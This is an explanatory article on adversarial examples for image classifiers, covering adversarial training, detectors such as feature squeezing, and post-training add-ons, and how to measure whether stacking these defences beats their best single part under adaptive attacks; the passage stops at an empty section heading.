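# Combining post-training defences with adversarial example detection and adversarial training

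## Adversarial examples, the three kinds of defence, and what it means to combine them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Defences fall into three broad families. Adversarial training exposes the model to adversarial examples while it learns. Detectors flag suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse to classify them. Post-training defences, or add-ons, change how a trained model handles inputs without retraining it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses a similar grouping, but has methods that clean up the input instead of add-ons.

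These kinds of defence act at different points in a system, so people who propose one often suggest combining it with the others. Whether the combination resists attack better than its best component has to be tested, and the result depends largely on how hard the testers try to break the combination as a whole.

### Adversarial examples and attackers

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that the model labels differently from the original, although a human gives both images the same label and perceives them as close together. Nobody can compute distance in human perception, so researchers use a mathematical norm instead. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for an image *x′* that the model labels as something other than *y*, with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε,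 where ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe the three norms commonly used to measure adversarial changes to an image. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker limited by L∞ may alter every pixel, but only slightly. L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. L0 is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

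A model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, means little without the norm and the budget. Much of the evidence on defences comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual L∞ budget there is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount moves the image a Euclidean (L2) distance of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5.

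Attackers also differ in what they know. The white-box attacker in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) knows the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, and lacks only the outcome of any random draws the system makes at test time. A query-only attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the final label. A white-box attacker can do anything a query-only attacker can, so when a query-only attack beats a white-box one on some defence, the white-box attack has probably malfunctioned. Athalye and colleagues list this among the warning signs of a defence that only looks strong.

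The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, computes which small change to the input would most increase the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), takes a step that way, and moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. For the L∞ norm each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

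where θ stands for the model's weights, α is the step size and Π is the move back inside the budget.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

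The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, training alternates between running PGD on a batch and updating the weights on the results. If the inner search were perfect, a low final loss would guarantee robustness on the training images within that budget. PGD is only a good approximation, but Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the loss it reached hardly varied, which suggests that much worse perturbations are at least hard to find by following gradients.

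Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to give researchers a common attack for comparing defended models fairly. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box method called FAB, and Square Attack, a query-only method with 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

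AutoAttack is also the default test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 L∞ budget, an ordinary model scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, scores 93.68% and 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Even so, an attacker can fool it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is much harder, and the best robust accuracy there is 42.66%.

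Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Faster variants take a single attack step but are somewhat weaker. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the only method that beat the paper's new single-step method used several steps and several times as much computation.

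Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, which papers on robustness seldom state explicitly. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. Under L∞, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images for CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points less accurate for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With only the exact matches, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 points on CIFAR-100.

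Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. A second defence could help against those other changes.

### Detectors

A system with a detector can decline to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines robustness in a way that allows systems with and without a detector to be compared. The system outputs either a class label or a rejection, written ⊥. It is robust on an image *x* if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every *x′* within the perturbation budget, outputs either the correct label or ⊥. An attack therefore succeeds only if the system mislabels *x′* and the detector fails to reject it.

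The requirement on the clean image rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything. It also means that false alarms lower the maximum robust accuracy a system can reach. Suppose the leading CIFAR-10 model is combined with a detector that has a 5% false positive rate. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the test images, the system accepts and correctly labels about 89% of clean images, down from 93.68%, and its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that.

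Rejecting an adversarial input can still give the attacker what they want. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input, which is safe but might suit an attacker who only wanted the drone gone. Detection also helps against query-only attackers, who normally need many failed attempts before one works, because an operator who notices the failures can cut off the client that sent them.

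### Defences added after training

Adversarial training requires the training data and the resources to train. Many people who run a classifier have neither. They may have downloaded the weights or bought the model from a supplier, and even with the original images they could hardly repeat a recipe like that of the leading CIFAR-10 model, which used 300 million additional synthetic images. Post-training defences appeal to these users. Athalye and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which the defender puts a preprocessor *g* in front of a pre-trained classifier *f*. The output *g*(*x*) stays close to *x* but ideally no longer contains the attacker's perturbation. Xu and colleagues did this for a pre-trained classifier of handwritten digits, using a filter that turns every pixel black or white, and said the step added almost no overhead.

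Some add-ons still need data. Xu and colleagues built a detector on feature squeezing, their name for simplifying an input before classifying it, and set its alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate images would exceed it. Setting the threshold requires ordinary images, but no adversarial examples or retraining.

A user without data can still benefit from adversarial training, since someone else may already have done it. RobustBench distributes robust models through its Model Zoo. A user can download one, put an add-on in front of it and a detector beside it, and have all three kinds of defence without training anything.

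### The stack as one system

It helps to write such an arrangement as a single function. Let *g* be a step applied to the input, *f* the base model, *h* a step applied to the model's output, and *D* a detector that returns 1 when it flags an input and 0 otherwise. The stack *S* is then

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \bot & \text{if } D(x) = 1 \\ \arg\max_k \; h(f(g(x)))_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

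where *k* runs over the classes. Any part may be missing: with no preprocessor, *g* returns its input unchanged, and with no detector, *D* is always 0. Adversarial training does not appear as a separate part because its whole effect lies in the weights of *f*. Some add-ons sit between the layers of the network, and these count as a change to *f* made after training. The detector may look at the raw input, at the model's outputs, or at anything in between.

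An attack on an image *x* with label *y* succeeds when the attacker submits an image *x′* such that ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *D*(*x′*) = 0, and the stack gives *x′* a label other than *y*. The budget ε applies to *x′* as submitted, before *g* processes it. The stack's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly when clean and for which no such *x′* exists.

Nobody can check every *x′*, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that survive. This count is an upper bound on the number that would survive every *x′*, and a stronger attack can lower it but never raise it.

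### Static and adaptive attacks

How tight that bound is depends on what the attack takes into account. In a static attack, the evaluator makes adversarial examples against *f* alone, ignoring the added defence, and then feeds them to the stack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of every part of the stack. Xu and colleagues used static attacks for their main results, with an adversary who had full access to the model but did not know about the input squeezing. They acknowledged this and left robustness against adaptive attackers largely to future work.

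*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences published with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But the tests were often too weak, and Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined. Their main practical conclusion was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a stack of defences than for a plain classifier. AutoAttack is not designed to evade a detector, and its three white-box components depend on gradients that an added defence may have made unreliable.

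Spoiled gradients are common enough that evaluators have standard remedies. Consider a preprocessor that rounds colours to 16 levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient through *g* is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow, even though adversarial examples may be plentiful. The remedy of Athalye and colleagues, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), is to run the real *g* when computing the output but to substitute a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. If *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, the approximation can simply be "no change", which gives

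$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EoT) against defences that rely on randomness, such as randomly resizing each image. EoT samples the random step many times and follows the average gradient. Both techniques are approximate and usually need more steps than plain PGD.

### Measuring the combined effect

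With these pieces in place the central quantity is easy to state. Let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the systems that use only one of the stack's defences each: the adversarially trained model on its own, an undefended model with only the preprocessor, an undefended model with only the detector. The combined effect is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{RA}(S) - \max_i \mathrm{RA}(S_i)$$

where RA is robust accuracy, with the same norm and budget throughout and with the strongest known attack on each system. A positive Δ means that the stack beats its best part.

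The last condition matters most. Both terms are upper bounds, so their difference can be too high or too low. In practice the error tends to favour the stack, because evaluators have had years to refine attacks on plain adversarially trained models but have often tested a new stack only with a general-purpose attack whose gradients the add-on disturbs.

One RobustBench entry adds MeanSparse, which modifies the internal features of a trained network, to the leading CIFAR-10 model. The combination scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.57 points above the base model's 73.71%. When evaluators reran the PGD components with BPDA, the score fell to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the base. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100, where the combination scores 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under BPDA, against 42.66% for the base. Since the best single part is at least as good as the base model, Δ is no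 higher than −0.61 points on CIFAR-10 and −0.41 on CIFAR-100, on the best attacks so far. These losses are small, and a better attack on the base model could still erase them, but the gains measured under AutoAttack are gone. Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack score alone, names the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

For stacks with a detector, Δ is informative only if it is reported with the false positive rate and the accuracy on clean images. Under attack, a rejected input counts as a success for the defender, so an oversensitive detector can raise robust accuracy while rejecting many legitimate inputs.

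### What "composes with" can mean

Xu and colleagues wrote that feature squeezing can "easily be composed" with defences that operate on the model, since it changes only the inputs. Such phrases are common in the literature and can express three claims of very different strength.

The weakest sense of combining defences is compatibility, which means that the parts can run together. One successful run is enough to prove it. A preprocessor that takes an image and returns an image will fit in front of any image classifier, and a detector that reads the classifier's outputs will fit behind it. The argument that defences can be combined because some act on inputs and others on weights establishes only compatibility.

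A stronger claim is that the parts do not harm one another, so the stack is at least as good as its best part, both on clean images and under attack. This can fail in either setting. On clean images, a filter may discard detail that the model relies on; one of the smoothing filters that Xu and colleagues tried cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%. Under attack, a preprocessor may enlarge the perturbation it was meant to remove. Rounding to 16 levels, for example, leaves neighbouring levels 17/255 apart. A tiny change to a pixel near the midpoint between two levels can therefore become a change of 17/255, more than twice the 8/255 that the model was trained to withstand. Rounding also erases other small changes completely, so its net effect could help or hurt, and finding out requires attacking the full pipeline.

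Gain, the strongest claim, means that the combination outperforms its best component, or Δ > 0. This claim matters to a user who already has an adversarially trained model and is deciding whether to add another defence. Tramèr and colleagues observe that many papers claim a benefit from combining a new defence with adversarial training, but that many of these combinations turned out less robust than adversarial training alone. They explain that when the trainer generates adversarial examples through a new defence that disturbs the gradients, the training attack finds only weak examples and the model never learns to resist strong ones. A defence added to a finished model avoids this problem because the weights are already fixed, but it can still enlarge perturbations or raise false alarms. Combining similar components does not guarantee a gain either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017)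 reports that a detector built from two complementary kinds of squeezing failed against an adaptive attacker.

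## How defences added after training work

A defence added after training can change the input before it reaches the model, the activations inside the network, or the output. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, count only changes to inputs and outputs as post-training defences, but some methods that change the inside of a trained network need no training either. The access a defender needs depends on where the defence acts. For example, someone who can reach a classifier only through a web interface can filter the images they send to it but cannot change its activations.

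### Squeezing the input

Feature squeezing rests on the idea that images carry more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work in. A squeezer maps many slightly different images to the same simplified one. The simplest squeezer in the work of Xu and colleagues lowers the colour depth. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, reducing a value *v* to *i* bits means multiplying by 2^*i* − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number and dividing back:

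$$q_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,v\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

Reducing a pixel to three bits means multiplying its value by 7, rounding to the nearest integer and dividing by 7. A pixel of 0.60 becomes 4.2, rounds to 4 and ends up as 0.571. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.63, the product is 4.41, which also rounds to 4, so the change disappears. Raising it to 0.65 gives 4.55, which rounds to 5, and the output becomes 0.714.

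Reducing an image to one bit per pixel turns every pixel black or white, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.30 then cannot change the result for any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. This suits handwritten digits, where most pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. Colour photographs lose visible detail below four bits per channel, so the usable settings for them are four or five bits, which erase only much smaller changes.

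Rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically. The median filter addresses that case by sliding a small window over the image and replacing each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 2 × 2 window contains 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and an attacker's 1.00, the filter takes the greater of the two middle values, 0.25. This removes the attacker's white dot, because a single extreme value in the window is never the median.

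Non-local smoothing searches a larger area around each small patch of the image for similar patches, and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. If the perturbation averages out to zero across the similar patches, most of it cancels, while edges survive because they appear in all of them. A setting written 13-3-2 means a search area of 13 × 13 pixels, patches of 3 × 3 pixels and a filter strength of 2.

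Many other transformations could serve as squeezers. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) explores cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression and two more elaborate ways of rebuilding an image. It calls such defences model-agnostic because they try to remove the perturbation from the input instead of changing how the model learns. It also presents the randomness and non-differentiability of its two best methods as strengths, but attackers can get around these properties with EoT and BPDA.

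Xu and colleagues advise against using a squeezer as the only defence. With the one-bit filter, an attacker can submit an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the filter turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

### From squeezer to detector

That grey image gives itself away if the system also runs the model on the unfiltered version, because the two outputs will probably disagree. The detector uses this disagreement. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's vector of class probabilities for an image *x*, and *s* a squeezer. The score is the L1 distance between the two vectors, that is, the sum of the absolute differences:

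$$\mathrm{score}_s(x) = \sum_k \left| f(x)_k - f(s(x))_k \right|$$

Each vector sums to 1, so the score is twice the amount of probability that squeezing moves between classes. It is 0 when the outputs are identical and 2 when the model puts all its probability on one class before squeezing and on a different one after.

Different squeezers undo different perturbations, and the defender does not know which attack to expect. The joint detector therefore computes a score for each squeezer, takes the largest, and flags the image if this exceeds a threshold. Here is an example with three classes and invented probabilities:

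| | No squeezing | Lower colour depth | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Score | | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial image | (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) | (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) |
| Score | | 0.24 | 1.64 |

The joint scores are 0.20 and 1.64. With a threshold of 1.14, about what Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second. It would have missed the attack if it had used only lower colour depth.

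When the detector accepts an image, the system returns the model's label for the unsqueezed version. The squeezed copies are used only for comparison, so in the notation of the previous section the detector is *D*, and *g* leaves the image unchanged. A squeezer used as a filter takes the place of *g*. These are different defences even when they use the same squeezer, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the other. In their test with adversarially trained models, Xu and colleagues used a one-bit filter without the detector.

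The score does not depend on whether squeezing changes the label. If the model gives an adversarial image class probabilities of (0.46, 0.51, 0.03) and its squeezed copy (0.60, 0.37, 0.03), the label changes, but the score is only 0.28 and the image passes. A threshold of 1.14 requires 57% of the probability to move between classes, so the detector can miss images that the model misclassifies with low confidence.

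Xu and colleagues scored roughly 450 to 550 ordinary images from each dataset to set a threshold that would limit false positives to 5%. On fresh images, the false positive rate was 3.98% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 4.93% for CIFAR-10, but 8.33% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Samples of that size are apparently too small to estimate the rate very precisely. Taking the maximum score over several squeezers also raises the false positive rate, because each ordinary image is judged by the squeezer that damaged it most. A detector with three squeezers has to run the model four times per image.

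All of these steps are deterministic, so an attacker can practise against them in advance. One remedy is to make the squeezing random. Xu and colleagues tried drawing the cutoff of the one-bit filter from a normal distribution around 0.5. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) proposes Randomized Squeezing, which combines feature squeezing with a random change to the input and works on pre-trained classifiers.

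### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, rely on randomness alone. Their networks normally take images of 299 × 299 pixels. The defence resizes each image to a random side length from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 and fills the rest with zeros. An image with side length *n* fits into the frame in (332 − *n*)² positions, which gives

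$$\sum_{n=299}^{330} (332 - n)^2 = 12{,}528$$

possible patterns. This number makes the defence look more unpredictable than it is. If all 32 side lengths are equally likely, an image of side 330 has only four possible positions, and each of those turns up once in 128 runs on average. A given position of the smallest size turns up once in 34,848.

An attack that takes many small steps fits its perturbation closely to one network and one alignment of pixels, so slightly shifting or rescaling the image can ruin it. A perturbation made in a single large step is less closely fitted and survives these changes better. Adversarial training was already known to help against single-step attacks, so Xie and colleagues proposed putting the random layers in front of an adversarially trained network to defend against both kinds. This is a more specific reason for combining the defences than the usual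 one, that one acts on inputs and the other on weights. But it assumes that attackers fit the perturbation to one pattern or a few. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that attacks built to survive the transformations later broke such defences.

The random layers only slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of the networks tested classified correctly without these layers, accuracy with them was between 97.3% and 99.3%. Accuracy would drop considerably if the image sizes varied much more, which limits how much randomness the defender can add. For a competition entry, Xie and colleagues narrowed the range of sizes to 310 to 330 and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns, which requires running the network 30 times per image.

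### Pruning inside the network

The layers of a network pass lists of numbers, called activations, from one to the next. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, delete a random selection of these numbers on every run and enlarge the rest to compensate. Large activations are more likely to survive. In a layer with activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of picking activation *j* in a single draw is

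$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

The method makes *r* draws with replacement, so it can pick the same activation repeatedly. The chance that activation *j* never comes up is (1 − *p_j*)^*r*. Activations that never come up become zero, and the method divides each of the others by its chance of coming up at least once:

$$h'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_j}{1 - (1 - p_j)^r} & \text{if drawn at least once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

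The division makes the expected value of each new activation equal to the old one.

In a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities per draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After four draws, the chances of being kept are about 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. Dividing each kept activation by its chance of being kept raises the values to 4.60, 3.95, 3.39 and 2.91. The smallest activation is usually removed, but nearly triples when it is kept. Averages stay the same within the layer, but the nonlinear steps that follow do not preserve them, so the network's final output can drift.

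Using fewer draws makes the network more random but less accurate, while a very large number keeps almost all activations and leaves its behaviour unchanged. Dhillon and colleagues mostly used as many draws as the layer has activations. In a large layer, this keeps at most about 63% of them, because some are drawn more than once. This setting lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 89.8% to 83.3%.

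Dropout, a common training technique, also deletes random activations, but with the same probability for each. When applied to a trained network, it removes large activations as readily as small ones and lowers accuracy more. Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding noise to weights or activations, rescaling them at random, and pruning weights, but none of these gave appreciable robustness. They did not establish why their own method did better. They also observed that iterative attacks on the pruned network were noisier and required far more computation than attacks on the original. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore come from a weakened attack.

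### Changing the output scores

An output step changes the model's class scores before the system returns them. It might change (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), which makes the model look less certain but keeps the first class ranked highest.

If the output step never changes which class ranks first, the system gives every image the same label with or without it, so the same adversarial examples fool both versions. True robust accuracy is therefore identical, and any measured gain comes from the attack searching less effectively. A white-box attacker can ignore the step and attack the underlying model, and the step does not affect an attacker who sees only labels. It can therefore hinder only attackers who use the returned scores to guide their search. *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction* (Wang and Diao, 2023) describes one such defence as effective only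 against these attackers.

Designers also have to make sure that the defence doesn't change the predicted label. Rounding scores of 0.41 and 0.39 to one decimal place, for instance, turns both into 0.4 and produces a tie.

### Attaching an add-on to an adversarially trained model

These methods don't change the weights, so they can be applied to an adversarially trained network as easily as to any other. Even activation pruning changes only the network's activations.

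The base model's robustness may not carry over to the stack. Suppose the model labels an image *x* correctly under every perturbation up to ε. In the stack, the model receives *g*(*x* + δ), where δ is the attacker's perturbation and *g* is the transformation applied by the defence. If this transformed image always lies within ε of *x*, the stack is also robust on *x*. Otherwise, the model receives images that its training did not cover.

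Squeezers differ in whether they can enlarge a perturbation. Rounding can, as the previous section described. A median filter cannot in the L∞ norm, because if no pixel differs by more than ε between two images, no median does either. The filtered adversarial image therefore stays within ε of the filtered clean one, but the filtered clean image is slightly blurred, and the model has to be robust around that blurred version. In the L2 norm, a median filter can enlarge a perturbation, because one altered pixel can be the median of several windows. With a 2 × 2 window, the Euclidean distance can double. A randomly resized image cannot be compared directly with *x* because it has a different number of pixels, so only testing can show whether the model is robust to it.

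Adversarially trained models seem to lose little accuracy on clean images when mild defences are added after training. Random resizing lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained network by 0.8 percentage points, and that of an ordinary network with the same architecture by 0.7. Activation pruning lowered the accuracy of Dhillon and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 75.0% to 74.1%, compared with a drop of 6.5 points for their ordinary model.

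According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), earlier transformations strong enough to remove adversarial perturbations also greatly reduce the accuracy of a normally trained classifier, so many defences of this type retrain the classifier on transformed images. One of its examples is Raff and colleagues' Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random selection from a large set of transformations in random order (*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, 2022). A defence that requires retraining is no longer an add-on, and putting the same transformations in front of an existing adversarially trained model omits the retraining that made them workable.

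Detectors pose a different problem, because each threshold is set for one particular model. Xu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet. Those models also differed in their data, but an earlier version of the detector used 0.3076 with another MNIST classifier, about a hundred times the later MNIST value. That version combined the squeezers slightly differently, which may account for part of the gap. A user who replaces an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one should expect to set the threshold again, since the old one could be too low and cause many false alarms, or too high and let attacks through.

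Other defences added after training can also change the detector's score. If the model sits behind a random resizing layer, its output for the same image varies from run to run, so the detector's score is above zero even without squeezing. If an output step flattens the model's scores before the detector reads them, the distances the detector measures shrink. The defender has to set the detector's threshold on the complete system, or let the detector read the model's scores before the output step.

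Duddu and colleagues tested the rule that two defences combine well exactly when they act at different stages, such as during training and after it. Its balanced accuracy was 40% on eight combinations from earlier work and 36% on 30 new ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The rule does not account for later defences that override earlier ones. Most of the combinations paired protections against different risks, such as adversarial training with watermarks that prove ownership of a model, so the percentages do not apply directly to stacks against adversarial examples. Overriding can still happen in those stacks, for example when a filter moves images out of the region where adversarial training had made the model robust.

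### Add-ons that need data or another model

Some defences, such as Bayesian Boundary Correction, leave the base model untouched but still require a lot from the defender. Wang and Diao attach small two-layer networks to the classifier's logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. If *z*(*x*) are the original logits and *u* is a small network, the corrected logits are *z*(*x*) + *u*(*z*(*x*)). The system averages the predictions of five such corrections. Unlike the output steps above, it can change the predicted label.

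Wang and Diao call their method a "post-train black-box defense" that requires no knowledge of the classifier's architecture or parameters. One reason they give for avoiding retraining is that some owners cannot share their training data, yet their own algorithm needs that data. Each round takes a batch of labelled training images and generates further images near them, including adversarial ones, by following gradients with respect to the pixels. Those gradients run through the frozen classifier, so a user who can only send it queries could not compute them. To keep the adversarial images realistic, the method also uses a measure of visual similarity based on a network trained on ImageNet. "Post-train" is accurate because the classifier's weights stay fixed, but "black-box" is a stretch.

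The robustness figures also need careful reading because they vary greatly with the attack. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, Wang and Diao report 93.7% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, against 0% for the undefended model. This would be far above the accuracy of any adversarially trained model. But they found AutoAttack hard to defend against and had to modify the method. Adding random noise to the input brought accuracy under AutoAttack to 6.3%. More noise brought it to 13.3% but reduced clean accuracy to 85.2%. They also tried a detector that flags an image when added noise changes its label. It caught 63.2% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 11.0% of clean images.

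In a last variant, Wang and Diao replaced the base model with one trained by a more robust method, which gives up the advantage of not retraining. The correction then raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.5% to 15.5%. In that test, one version of PGD, a white-box attack, left accuracy at 85.4%, while Square Attack, which uses only queries, reduced it to 44.8%. When a query-only attack beats a white-box one, it is a warning sign that the gradients are unreliable. Wang and Diao argue that their gradients are sound, but they also show that the gradients approach zero as they attach more networks, and they credit the robustness to this. PGD relies on gradients and cannot make progress when they vanish, so the 93.7% figure is weak evidence of how many adversarial examples exist.

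Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, aim to protect a deployed classifier quickly, without altering it and with very little data. They call this task Rapid Plug-in Defender. Their method, CeTaD, puts a transformer already trained on another task, such as the language model BERT or an image model, in front of the classifier. The transformer computes a correction, which the system adds to the image. The defender tunes only 36,864 of the transformer's parameters, in the layers that normalise activations, so that the classifier labels a handful of adversarial examples correctly. This takes at most half an hour on one GPU.

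CeTaD and random resizing have very different requirements, although Wu and colleagues mark both as needing no clean data in a table comparing defences. CeTaD needs about one correctly labelled adversarial example per class, a transformer already trained elsewhere, and a classifier through which the defender can compute gradients. In practice, the defender must either obtain labelled examples of real attacks or make them from ordinary labelled images.

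The method also greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. Placing BERT in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 44.34% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.75% to 68.75%. With another classifier, clean accuracy was 35.94%, 41.80% or 69.73% depending on the random seed, which determined both the ten training examples and the test images. Knowledge from the transformer's earlier training seems to contribute little to robustness, since a transformer with random weights reached 42.39% under attack, two points less than BERT, though the test used only 512 images. The main attacks were static because they targeted only the classifier. In another test the attacker also had access to the defender, but Wu and colleagues retuned the defender after each round of attacks, so the test does not show how well a fixed defender would resist them.

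Like a detection threshold, CeTaD's tuning is specific to the model it was made for. When Wu and colleagues moved a BERT defender tuned for a CIFAR-100 classifier to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a different architecture, accuracy under attack was only 7.42%, which is worse than guessing. The transfer worked well between two classifiers with the same architecture.

A purifier's effectiveness can depend heavily on the data used to train its auxiliary model. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and ideally the perturbation with it. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that distorts the image's geometry. Accuracy under attack was 71.88% with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 but 0.59% with one trained on ImageNet, although the ImageNet model gave slightly higher accuracy on clean images.

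Xu and colleagues describe several older methods with similar needs. MagNet trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on a whole dataset and uses it as both a filter and a detector. Another defence applies principal component analysis to a clean dataset and keeps only the main directions of variation in each input. This destroys the spatial layout that convolutional networks depend on. Kernel density detection compares an input's activations in the middle of the network with those of known legitimate inputs.

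The table lists what a defender needs besides the base model. "Nothing" means the method runs without data, but choosing a sensible strength, such as the number of bits or draws, still takes some ordinary images unless the defender uses someone else's settings.

| Defence | Acts on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower colour depth, median filter or non-local smoothing, as a filter | Input | Nothing |
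| Random resizing and padding | Input | Nothing |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Activations | Nothing, but the defender must be able to edit the network's computation |
| Score changes that preserve the label | Output | Nothing, in principle |
| Feature-squeezing detector | Input and output | Some ordinary inputs (about 500 in the original tests), again for each base model |
| Principal component analysis | Input | Statistics of a clean dataset, normally the training set |
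| Kernel density detector | Activations | Stored activations of legitimate inputs |
| MagNet | Input | An autoencoder trained on the full dataset |
| DiffPure | Input | A diffusion model trained on similar images |
| CeTaD | Input | A pre-trained transformer, about one labelled adversarial example per class, and gradients through the base model |
| Bayesian Boundary Correction | Output | Labelled training data, a similarity network trained on ImageNet, and gradients through the base model |

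## Tests with attacks that ignore the added defence

An early experiment on handwritten digits shows why people expect add-ons to combine well with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues put their one-bit filter, which turns every pixel black or white, in front of adversarially trained models, and the combination resisted attacks better than either defence alone. Other groups later paired a detector with adversarial training or with an add-on, and all of them used static attacks, made against the base model alone.

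### A one-bit filter in front of adversarially trained models

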